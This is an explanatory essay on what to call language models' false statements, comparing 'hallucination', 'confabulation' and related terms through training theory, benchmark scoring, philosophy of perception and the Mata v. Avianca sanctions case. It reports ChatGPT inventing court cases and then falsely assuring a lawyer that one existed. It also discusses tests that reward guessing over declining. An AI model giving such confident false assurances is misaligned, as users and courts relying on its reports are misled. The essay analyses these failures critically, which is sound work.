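# What to call a language model's false statements: hallucination, confabulation, bullshit, incoherence or error

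## How do language models come to say false things?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by computing what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write software and draft legal papers. Much of their output is accurate, but some is false, and the false parts usually have the same grammar, tone and level of detail as the accurate ones.

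Engineers and journalists mostly call a language model's false statements "hallucination". Philosophers, clinicians and other engineers have objected to the word and proposed "confabulation", "bullshit", "fabrication", "incoherence" or plain "error" instead. Most of these words had settled uses in psychiatry, philosophy, law or everyday speech before anyone applied them to software, and they carry assumptions from those uses. A neutral term is *false output*, meaning an untrue statement that a language model generates and that the text presents as fact.

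### How a model writes text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "The lawyer walked into the", it spreads over "room", "office", "courtroom" and many others. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps hundreds of times to produce a whole answer.

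Pantsar and Fabry (2024) note in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a chatbot can choose at random among the most probable tokens instead of always picking the top one, which gives its text something like the variety of human writing. This is called *sampling*, and because of it the same question can get different answers on different tries. The earlier part of a conversation also stays in the sequence, so if one answer contains a false statement, the model computes the next answer partly from that statement.

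The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers) until it gives high probability to the text in a very large collection of documents. They minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. A text given probability 0.5 enters the average as 0.69, and one given 0.01 enters as 4.6. The formula has no separate term for truth, but fitting the documents still reproduces many facts because people write down many true things. Whether a model trained this way also has some internal record of which statements are true is a separate, empirical question.

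In *post-training*, developers adjust the model again with human ratings, checked answers or other rewards to make its replies more useful and accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current practice for reasoning models, which is to use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. This removes some false output. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Intermediate steps can make up for a clumsy representation of letters, but they help less when the training documents never contained the fact in question.

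### Mata v. Avianca

In a 2023 lawsuit against the airline Avianca, Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents in which a bankruptcy had paused the treaty's time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

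Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. He first asked for an argument and got a general answer with no case law. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. Six of the decisions cited in the resulting brief did not exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the decisions it cited.

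One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a volume and page in the Federal Reporter, and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. The docket number and the Reporter citation each belong to another case. The text opens with a claim over the death of a George Varghese, then switches without explanation to an Anish Varghese who could not board an overbooked flight. Several of the decisions it cites do not exist, and others deal with something else. When Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on two standard legal databases. ChatGPT also gave him some real cases. He testified that he had been able to authenticate two through his firm's own research service.

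Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions. He found bad faith in the lawyers, who had stood by the opinions after both Avianca and the court reported that they could not find them. He wrote that the chatbot "fabricated" the cases and that, when Schwartz told it to provide some, it "complied by making them up". Schwartz said that ChatGPT had been responding "without regard for the truth". Each of these three ordinary English phrases has since acquired a theoretical counterpart.

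### Why training produces false output

Kalai and colleagues (three at OpenAI, one at Georgia Tech) explain language models' false statements statistically, with one part of the explanation for each stage of training.

The part on pretraining starts from a favourable assumption, that the training documents contain no errors at all. A model fitted to them will still produce some, and the proof goes by way of an easier task. Imagine a classifier that receives a statement and has to label it valid or erroneous, where half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

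err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the share of statements it mislabels when used as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny when there are many ways of being wrong. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model puts on the statements it labels valid and the probability those statements have in the training distribution. If a model cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones, it will also write false ones. When the last two terms are small, its error rate in writing will be at least about twice its error rate in labelling.

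Some types of statement are easy to sort into true and false. Models rarely misspell words, for example, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays are harder because nothing else about a person predicts the date. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, none in the right season.

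For arbitrary facts of this sort, the theory gives a minimum expected error rate. It is based on the *singleton rate*, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while another person's may appear only in an obituary. The singleton rate can be used to estimate how much is missing from the data, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that occur there only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet in the log is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the data lacked. A model that answers such a question with a date will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. The errors need not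 fall on the facts that appeared once, since those facts are used only to estimate how much the model has never seen.

The full theorem subtracts three terms: δ, a second term that is about half a percentage point for birthdays, and a third that depends on sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The third term is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 at a hundred million, so the simple rule applies only to large training sets.

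None of this makes false output inevitable. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise declines. The theorem excludes only a model that is both well calibrated to its training text and free of error on arbitrary facts. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because while δ is not zero, some simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the cross-entropy. The paper also lists sources of error other than rare facts, including problems too hard to compute, questions unlike anything in the training data, and mistakes in the training documents.

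Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it lacks the fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing instead. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, answering earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average and declining earns 0, so answering scores higher, as it would even at 1%. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, answering earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, and declining is much better. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Of ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers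 as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. They propose writing the penalty into the instructions of the tests that developers already compete on.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is weaker because the paper shows what the tests reward without comparing versions of one model trained under each scoring rule. Developers also set their own training rewards, and no leaderboard requires them to reward guessing. The account comes mostly from one developer, and proposing to fix the whole field's leaderboards assumes a view about who is responsible.

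It still fits *Mata* rather well. Legal citations have a regular form but arbitrary content, so the names of the parties do not predict the volume or the page. Schwartz also assumed in his prompts that suitable cases existed, and asked for more of them. But this is an inference from the output, since the court examined the lawyers' conduct and not how the 2023 system worked.

### How often it happens now

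Rates of false output depend on the questions and on the denominator. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, tests them with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model gains one point for a correct answer, loses one for an incorrect answer and scores zero for declining. Kalai's group recommends this kind of penalty. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%, and an answer at 20% confidence loses 0.6 points on average.

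When the test came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, answering 67% of questions correctly. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model must have answered about 24% of questions wrongly and the remaining 9% or so partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis define their "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, which for this model is 24 out of 33, or roughly 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 1%, because it declined or only partly answered nearly every question it did not get right.

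OpenAI's own figures are consistent with the rising index. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Without the question set and the denominator, these figures show little more than the direction of change, and they cannot be compared with the 24% or the 73%.

### Four questions for any name

The part of *Mata* that concerns people shows how much can depend on a word. Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research would have been merely unreasonable. "Bad faith" required that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that the cases did not exist and avoided confirming it. The sanction depended on which description applied, and that depended on Schwartz's state of mind.

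Names for false output differ in which mental states the model must have for the name to apply. A name might require experiences, intentions or beliefs, where a *belief* is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, is supposed to match it, and guides what its holder says and does. A statement can be false without the model having any of these, but it is insincere only if there is a gap between what the speaker believes and what the speaker says.

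Names also differ in the cause they imply. Calling a wrong letter a typo suggests that the writer knew the spelling and mistyped it, while calling it a misspelling leaves open whether the writer knew. Similarly, a name for false output may imply missing data, a faulty process, a motive, or no cause at all, and any cause it implies may be the wrong one.

The names also differ in which outputs they cover. Some apply only to false statements, while others describe how a statement came about and so also apply to true statements with the same origin. ChatGPT produced both *Varghese* and the two cases that Schwartz managed to authenticate, so a word that describes how it produced *Varghese* may well describe how it produced the real cases too.

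The remaining question is who is at fault, or what the remedy is. In his order, Castel blames lawyers who did not check, and the remedy is checking. Kalai's group puts much of the blame on test designers, and the remedy is a new scoring rule. A name that treats the model as the wrongdoer makes both of these faults and their remedies a little harder to see. A word's *commitment* is whatever a speaker has to accept on these four questions for the word to apply.

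### Literal, metaphorical, as-if and stipulated uses

The same word can commit one writer to more than another. A writer who uses a word *literally* accepts everything it implies, so if the word requires a belief, the writer is claiming that the model has one. Pantsar and Fabry doubt that many writers use mental words for chatbots literally, but they worry that some readers will take the words literally.

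A *metaphorical* use claims only that thinking about one thing helps us understand another. Pantsar and Fabry draw on conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. In this theory, a metaphor maps items from a source domain to a target domain. When people say they are "a little rusty today", the source is machines and the target is the mind, and the phrase works because hearers know what rust does to a machine.

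Someone who uses a word in the *as-if* sense is making a claim about prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on its matter and the laws of nature, and the design stance on what it was built to do. The *intentional stance* treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act rationally given those. As Pantsar and Fabry report the view, this can succeed whether or not the system really has such states. A person can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. The intentional stance can also fail, and a fair example is Schwartz asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. That question makes sense if put to a witness who knows the answer and wants to be believed. From the design stance, another confident sentence in the style of the earlier ones was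 always a likely reply.

A *stipulated* use gives the word a new technical definition that replaces its old meaning. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed in 2024. A fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution from which the training documents come, and a hallucination is any statement outside it. If a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement it produces that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, and no statement that appears there does, even if it is false. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues instead use the word for plausible falsehoods, and remark that this kind of hallucination differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. Theorems in either sense don't imply that the model has a mind, but readers who know only the ordinary word may misunderstand a result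 about stipulated hallucinations.

Pantsar and Fabry test the metaphorical use of such terms against three ways a metaphor can fail. First, the source and target may be too dissimilar. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out, among other things, that a snake can kill. Second, there may be no workable mapping between the two. Mathematics and poetry may have something in common, but in their view nobody has shown which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. This requirement is lenient, since a mapping may leave items out and may send several items to the same place. Third, the source may be unclear, as in "life is hell", where most people understand life better than they understand hell. A metaphor can fail in more than one of these ways, and Pantsar and Fabry do not claim that the list is complete. They use the test to reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", and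 propose dropping mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes altogether.

Every metaphor leaves something out, so differences between a model and a person don't show that a metaphor fails the similarity requirement until someone specifies which similarities it was meant to illuminate. The requirement of a clear source is also hard to meet, because specialists dispute the definitions of many words that everyone else uses without trouble. The test applies only to metaphors. A theorist who has defined "hallucination" by membership in a distribution has no mapping to defend, while a writer who means the word literally has the much harder task of showing that the model is in the state the word describes.

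## What does "hallucination" imply?

"Hallucination" came into computing as a name for something useful. In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published "Hallucinating Faces", a computer vision paper on enlarging small, blurred pictures. An enlarged picture needs more pixels than the original holds, so the software makes up the rest from patterns it has learned in other faces. In *AI Hallucinations*, a review of how researchers define the term, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) connect the same favourable sense with filling holes in pictures and synthesising new ones. Baker and Kanade's software was meant to invent pixels, and this would be a defect only for someone who needed to know what the face really looked like, such as a detective.

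Computer vision researchers later also used the word in a negative sense, for captioning software that mentions objects missing from the picture and for detection software that finds an object where one would normally be expected but there is none. The word has a similar negative sense in work on language. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles described translation systems whose output was fluent but had nothing to do with the input. Maleki and colleagues count this as an early account of hallucination in language models.

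### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers on summarisation then distinguished two types of hallucination, and the distinction is still in use. Joshua Maynez and colleagues (2020) applied "hallucination" to anything in a summary that is unfaithful to the input document. In an *intrinsic* hallucination, the model builds the unfaithful content from information in the document. In an *extrinsic* one, it ignores the document. In a widely cited 2023 survey, Ziwei Ji and colleagues instead defined the two types by comparing the output with the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic output.

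Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, made up an example of each. The Spanish sentence *Un niño saltó un arroyo para llegar al otro lado* means that a boy jumped over a creek to get to the other side. A translation that says "a girl" and "a river" contains intrinsic hallucinations, because the Spanish says a boy and a creek. A translation that says "a large creek" contains an extrinsic one, because the Spanish doesn't give the creek's size. The creek may have been large, so an extrinsic hallucination can be true.

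The metaphor is reasonable for tasks like these. The system's output should correspond to its input, roughly as what a person sees should correspond to what is in front of them. Adding a detail that isn't in the source is then a little like hallucinating. Turning a creek into a river is more like an illusion, in which someone sees a real thing wrongly.

A chatbot that answers from its parameters has no source text to match or distort. Schwartz, for example, had given ChatGPT no document when it generated the nonexistent case *Varghese*. People still call such output a hallucination, but the word may now mean that the output doesn't agree with the training data, the earlier conversation or the world.

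### 333 definitions

Maleki's group examined how much definitions of hallucination differed. They searched fourteen databases for English-language work from January 2013 to the start of October 2023. They adapted the query to each database because similar queries found one paper in PubMed Central and 1,445 records in Scopus. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, which they cut to 89 by requiring exact phrases. They report a total of 3,753 records (their counts for each database add up to 3,747). They reviewed these by hand and kept 333 that defined hallucination for language models, either independently or by referring to another paper.

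The search found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the end of the search period, academia and health accounted for 170 of the 333 definitions, and translation and summarisation for only 23. Even within translation, researchers variously described hallucinated text as fluent but irrelevant, fluent but inadequate, or abnormal and unrelated to the source.

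Many of the 333 definitions differ only in wording. "Unfaithful to the source" and "not supported by the input", for example, mean much the same thing. The more serious disagreement is over what a statement should be checked against. Suppose a report gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. One summary corrects the year without saying so, which makes it true but unfaithful to the report. Another faithfully repeats the mistake. The first counts as hallucination under the definition that Maynez and colleagues use. The second counts under one that Maleki and colleagues take from Stephanie Lin's work, which defines hallucination as a model's tendency to generate false statements. Both count under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which includes any departure from the user's input, the model's own earlier text or known facts.

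Broad definitions also cover very different kinds of mistakes. Berberette and colleagues asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x², and it answered 12. The derivative is 6x, so the right answer is 12x. They think the model confused "two times the derivative" with the second derivative, which is a reasonable guess from the output. A teacher would call that a misreading, but the broad definitions count it as a hallucination, just like an invented court case.

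Maleki's group used ChatGPT 3.5 to summarize what "hallucination" means in each field, and the summaries are so general ("deviating from factual correctness") that they blur the differences the review set out to find. The evidence for inconsistency is in the definitions themselves, which are printed in the review's appendix.

### Experience without a stimulus

The older meaning of "hallucination" is more stable. Pantsar and Fabry start from Wilkinson and colleagues' definition of hallucinations as "perceptual experiences that lack a sensory stimulus". Britain's National Health Service, as quoted by Berberette and colleagues, similarly describes them as hearing, seeing, smelling, tasting or feeling things that appear real but exist only in the mind. Hallucinations are a symptom of schizophrenia and of Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, but people with no disorder also have them, for instance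 after a bereavement. Specialists disagree about how to classify and explain hallucinations, which Pantsar and Fabry count against using the metaphor for language models, but the core of the definition is clear enough to work with.

If a model literally hallucinates, it is a subject with perceptual experiences, such as seeming to hear a voice or see a face. These experiences need not come with a false belief. For example, a widow who hears her husband's step on the stairs may know that he is dead. Chatbot users complain about confident false statements, but a hallucination doesn't by itself make anyone state anything.

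In its literal sense, "hallucination" also implies a cause, perception without the usual stimulus, and covers only the episodes that go wrong, because the accurate ones are simply perception. It excuses the speaker too, since people don't choose to hallucinate, and someone who honestly reports a hallucination is neither lying nor careless. When the word is applied to a commercial product, that excuse can easily extend to the company that sells it, or to a lawyer who files its output unread.

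### Perceiving and writing

Pantsar and Fabry's main objection is that a chatbot has no perceptual experiences, or at least that nobody has evidence of any. They count as conscious experiences both states that have a felt quality and states whose content is available for further processing, such as deliberate reasoning. It may be less clear that systems that accept pictures and sound lack states of the second kind. If a model describes a dog in a photograph of an empty street, it has at least received an input, made something like a detection, and produced information that the rest of the answer can use. Pantsar and Fabry discuss only text. They say that their points extend to such systems with the necessary changes, but don't work out what those changes would be. The objection seems right for a text-only exchange like Schwartz's, because nothing in it functioned as a sense.

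They also object that hallucination belongs to perception, whereas a chatbot's output is language production, which cognitive scientists generally treat as a kind of action. A patient who tells a doctor about hearing a voice first has the experience and then reports it. When someone says "ChatGPT hallucinated a citation", the citation is itself the report. For the sentence to be literally true, the model must have been in an earlier state in which it seemed to the model that the cited source existed, and the text must then have described that state. Researchers can look for such states, but people who use the word in the ordinary way are not claiming to have found one.

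### One process for true and false output

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* objects that "hallucination" misses that ChatGPT is not trying to say things about the world, whether its statements are true or false. The model also produces both kinds of statement in the same way, token by token. According to this objection, if hallucinating is a departure from how a mind normally works, then a false output is not a hallucination, because the model is working as it normally does.

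How well the word "hallucination" fits a language model's false statements depends partly on an old dispute about perception. A man who sees a dagger and a man who hallucinates one may be unable to tell their situations apart. On the *common-kind* view, both are in the same kind of mental state, but the states have different causes. *Disjunctivists* hold that when someone sees a dagger, the dagger itself is part of the experience. A hallucination has no dagger in it, so they consider it a different kind of state, however similar it seems.

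Disjunctivism supports the objection less than it first seems to. It holds that hallucinating and perceiving are two kinds of state, whereas a model has only one kind of process for everything it writes. But many disjunctivists allow that the same events could occur in the brain in both cases, and place the difference in the person's relation to the dagger. On their view, two states can involve the same process and still differ in kind.

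The objection is weaker still on the common-kind view, which holds that a single kind of state can be accurate or inaccurate depending on its causes. Something similar is true of models. The same procedure generates "Paris" and the docket number of *Varghese*, but many documents about France contributed to the answer "Paris". No document about *Varghese* could have contributed to the docket number, because the case never existed.

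"Hallucination" also implies a lapse from normal working. Pantsar and Fabry think that factual mistakes are unlikely to come from hardware defects or software bugs. In their view, training has probably failed to pick up the patterns needed for accurate answers, and a system designed to be right most of the time is bound to make some mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' theorem that a well-calibrated model will make some errors about rare facts partly supports this view. But developers go on to train chatbots for accuracy and sell them as sources of information, so a chatbot that gives a false answer fails at that purpose. The false answer is also an exception if the model is right about most ordinary questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside the model differs on those occasions, because knowing that it produces all text one token at a time does not settle the question.

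### The case for keeping the word

A defender of the term can accept most of these objections and reply that technical words lose their original associations. Pantsar and Fabry themselves mention examples that Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre collected: AI researchers borrowed "neuron" from the brain sciences, and brain scientists borrowed "circuit" and "coding" in return. Hardly anyone who trains an artificial neural network thinks it contains biological cells. "Hallucination" might be losing its original associations too. Maleki and colleagues note that "hallucinate" was a word of the year for 2023 and that Dictionary.com recorded a 46% rise in searches for it. But people mostly look up words they are unsure of, so the rise may not show that the new meaning is settled.

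The word also has working definitions. Using Ji's, two people can mark "girl" in a translation as intrinsic and "large" as extrinsic without thinking about minds. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who mainly criticize the rival term "bullshit", argue that imperfect metaphors like "hallucination" can still help people understand language models. Berberette and colleagues want to drop "hallucination" because they think it misleads people who take it too literally, but they would replace it with other terms from human psychology, such as "source amnesia" for when a model cannot identify where its information came from.

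Pantsar and Fabry give several answers to the objection that this dispute is only about words. Their point that people who propose rival metaphors think the choice matters is weak evidence, since people often argue over words that make no difference. Their worry that readers will take the words literally is a better answer, because people are far more likely to make that mistake about a program that converses fluently than about a thermostat. How many readers are misled, and whether "hallucination" adds to the stigma of mental illness, as some psychiatric researchers fear, are empirical questions.

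Another possible defence is that the metaphor draws on the everyday idea of seeing things that aren't there, so experts' disagreements about hallucination don't affect it. Pantsar and Fabry reply that ordinary people probably don't share one idea of hallucination either, but they are extrapolating from evidence about other words, such as "pain", "lying" and "vision".

The comparison with "neuron" is weakest in medicine. People forget a metaphor's original meaning most easily when they don't need it, but clinicians use "hallucination" in its original sense every day. If a psychiatrist uses a chatbot to summarise the notes on a patient who hears voices, "there is a hallucination in the summary" could mean that the patient had one or that the software made something up. Of the 333 definitions in the review, 82 came from health, more than from any other field except academia.

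### Does a definition remove the commitments?

OpenAI used the word with some unease in its report on its model GPT-4. As Pantsar and Fabry quote it, the report defines hallucinating as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", and cites both Maynez's group, who were concerned with documents, and Lin's, who were concerned with falsehood. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the term "may suggest anthropomorphization", which could cause harm or give people wrong ideas about how the model learns, but kept using it. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" may hide a weakness of the product better than "mistake" would. The word has a history in both AI research and marketing, which Pearson (2024) covers in *Why "Hallucination"?*.

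Within a proof or a marking scheme, a stipulated definition removes the word's implications about mental states, and a theorem about hallucination would still hold if the word were "blip". But whoever writes the definition has to choose a standard. If they define hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source, they have to say which source, and there may be no obvious one when a chatbot answers an open question.

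Outside the proof, a definition gives less protection against the word's ordinary meaning, because there are so many definitions that a reader often cannot tell which one a writer means and is likely to fall back on the ordinary one. Some definitions even attribute mental states to the model. Maleki and colleagues record a 2022 definition in which the model asserts inaccurate facts that it "falsely believes to be correct", and a 2023 definition of artificial hallucinations as a "distortion of perception" in language models. Some of the people who were supposed to settle the word's meaning seem to have been misled by it. The blogger von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, compares words to the handles of a box, which make lifting harder when they are in the wrong place.

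Replacing "hallucination" with its definition shows whether a sentence relies on the word's other associations. "The summary contains two hallucinations" can become "The summary contains two statements that the source does not support" without losing its point. But Bown reports in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed hallucinations were a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity. Under OpenAI's own definition, he would be praising nonsensical or untruthful content. His remark is persuasive only if "hallucination" still suggests visions and invention, much as it did when the term referred to producing a sharper picture of a face. Bown replies that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong.

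## Does "confabulation" fit better?

Suppose a former office worker with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, has spent the past month on a hospital ward. A doctor asks what he did yesterday, and he replies that he went to the office and bought bread on the way home. Clinicians call this a *confabulation*. He isn't lying, and he isn't seeing or hearing things that aren't there. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in memory. People who confabulate typically believe what they say, and the events they invent tend to fit the rest of their lives.

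People may confabulate in response to a question or spontaneously, in undirected speech. *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, compares the first kind to a chatbot's answer to a prompt. It also contrasts confabulation with amnesia, in which a person loses memories without trying to fill the gaps. By that distinction, a model asked for an obscure birthday is amnesic if it answers "I don't know" and confabulating if it makes up a date.

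Some clinicians and journalists prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it describes what someone says rather than what they perceive. This avoids the objection to "hallucination" that a chatbot writes but has no senses. But "confabulation" also carries assumptions, which depend on how the word is defined.

### Memory, storytelling and evidence

Psychiatrists have often used the word "confabulation" since about 1900, and in 1998 the psychiatrist German Berrios traced how much its meaning had shifted since then. The philosopher William Hirstein separates mnemonic, linguistic and epistemic concepts of confabulation.

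For the mnemonic concept, Pantsar and Fabry quote a definition by the philosopher Sarah Robins (2020), on which a person confabulates when they seem to remember an event but the apparent memory has no relation to any event in their past. Either no such event happened, or any similarity is "entirely coincidental". So a confabulated memory can be true by luck. If the man on the ward had in fact gone to his office yesterday, but his answer had no connection to that visit, it would still be a confabulation.

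The linguistic concept of confabulation emphasizes the act of telling an untrue story or giving an untrue answer in conversation. It requires a speaker but explains little about why what they said is untrue.

On the epistemic concept, the fault lies in the speaker's grounds. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), Hirstein proposes that a person confabulates when she claims something, believes it and is confident of it, although the thought is ill-grounded, and she doesn't know that it is but should. This definition doesn't involve memory. A patient with Anton's syndrome, who is blind and unaware of it, may describe a doctor's tie. She isn't trying to remember anything, but she has no grounds for her description. In Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox's similar but looser description (2009), the speaker believes statements that may be inaccurate or badly supported, and may hold on to them despite counterarguments.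 Bortolotti and Cox report the complaint that this description is too vague without a theory of how confabulation arises.

Only one of these concepts therefore requires a memory gap. Both epistemic versions explicitly require belief, and seeming to remember something is at least very close to believing it. Someone who believes what they say is sincere, which is why clinicians sometimes call confabulation "honest lying".

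### The case for the word

Benj Edwards made an early case for "confabulation" in an Ars Technica article of April 2023. As Pantsar and Fabry quote him, Edwards grants that ChatGPT doesn't work like a brain and that the word is imperfect, but he thinks it is the better metaphor because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". When the model's data didn't contain some information, the model fills the gap with plausible words.

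"Confabulation" has an advantage over "hallucination" because it suggests a cause, filling a gap, that is sometimes right. Kalai and colleagues describe this happening with arbitrary facts such as a birthday, which the model supplies even though the training documents lacked it. The blogger Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, adds that a gap must have facts on either side. He argues that models get too much right, and too systematically, for their errors to be free invention, so he pictures them as joining dots.

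But plenty of false output doesn't come from a gap in the model's information. A model may repeat a popular misconception because it appears a thousand times in the training documents. De Boer and colleagues say that such a model is misinformed and isn't confabulating. A model that miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK isn't missing the word either, since it's in the prompt. "Confabulation" therefore covers only some false output. Nobody can tell from a single wrong answer whether the data were missing or mistaken, so a user who applies the word is often guessing at the cause.

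Doctors have argued for the word too. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, define confabulation as generating narrative details that are incorrect but "not recognized as such". They concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination", but favour it because it describes output built from patterns and context, and because they say it doesn't imply consciousness. The claim about consciousness is doubtful, because when they compare the two terms they describe confabulation as the production of a false memory, and a false memory is ordinarily something a person consciously seems to recall. The word does, however, avoid implying *sensory* consciousness.

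Smith and colleagues also suggest that false output probably comes from randomness in how models generate text. That can't be the whole explanation. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, a model that always chooses the most probable date will still be wrong nearly every time, though it will give the same wrong date whenever the question is repeated.

Their more ambitious argument compares a language model to the brain's left hemisphere working alone, and a human who checks its output to the missing right hemisphere. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, and they cite the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist for the view that a dominant left hemisphere is literal-minded, fond of order and unrealistically pleased with itself. They think artificial counterparts of empathy may be years away, but they expect to see several specialised models working together very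 soon, linked in a structured way like the parts of the brain. The analogy is memorable but adds little. Judge Castel concluded that a person should check the output, and he did so without any neuroanatomy. The comparison also doesn't help a hospital decide how much checking is enough.

Another reason for the change is stigma. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* describes an exchange of letters in JAMA Internal Medicine in which Joseph Thornton argued that citing references that don't exist is confabulation. Teva Brender agreed that "hallucination" is stigmatising and that people should stop using it, but had reservations about the replacement. The change may do little for patients, because people with dementia and brain injuries confabulate, and there is no obvious reason they would mind being compared to a faulty chatbot less than people who hear voices do.

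The exchange continued in the journal NEJM AI, where Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception and that "confabulation" is a better-calibrated borrowing. He then proposes a functional typology, with clinical settings in mind, that separates ordinary from delusional confabulation. Classifying by function avoids any claim about what happens inside the model, but "delusional" is hard to use without implying one. In psychiatry a delusion is a false belief, so a clinician who hears a model's confabulation called delusional may well suppose that the model believed the false statement.

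### Is everyone confabulating?

In their Undark essay *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu accept that "confabulation" describes what goes wrong better than "hallucination" does, because the model fills in gaps in its training data. But they object that doctors use both words for the results of a malfunction. The argument that a model's false output isn't a malfunction therefore applies to "confabulation" as well.

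It applies less strongly, however, because healthy people also confabulate. Pantsar and Fabry list young children, hypnotised adults and participants in experiments on decisions and moral reasoning as examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in a talk transcribed in Marcus's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that confabulations are "exactly what people do, we do it all the time".

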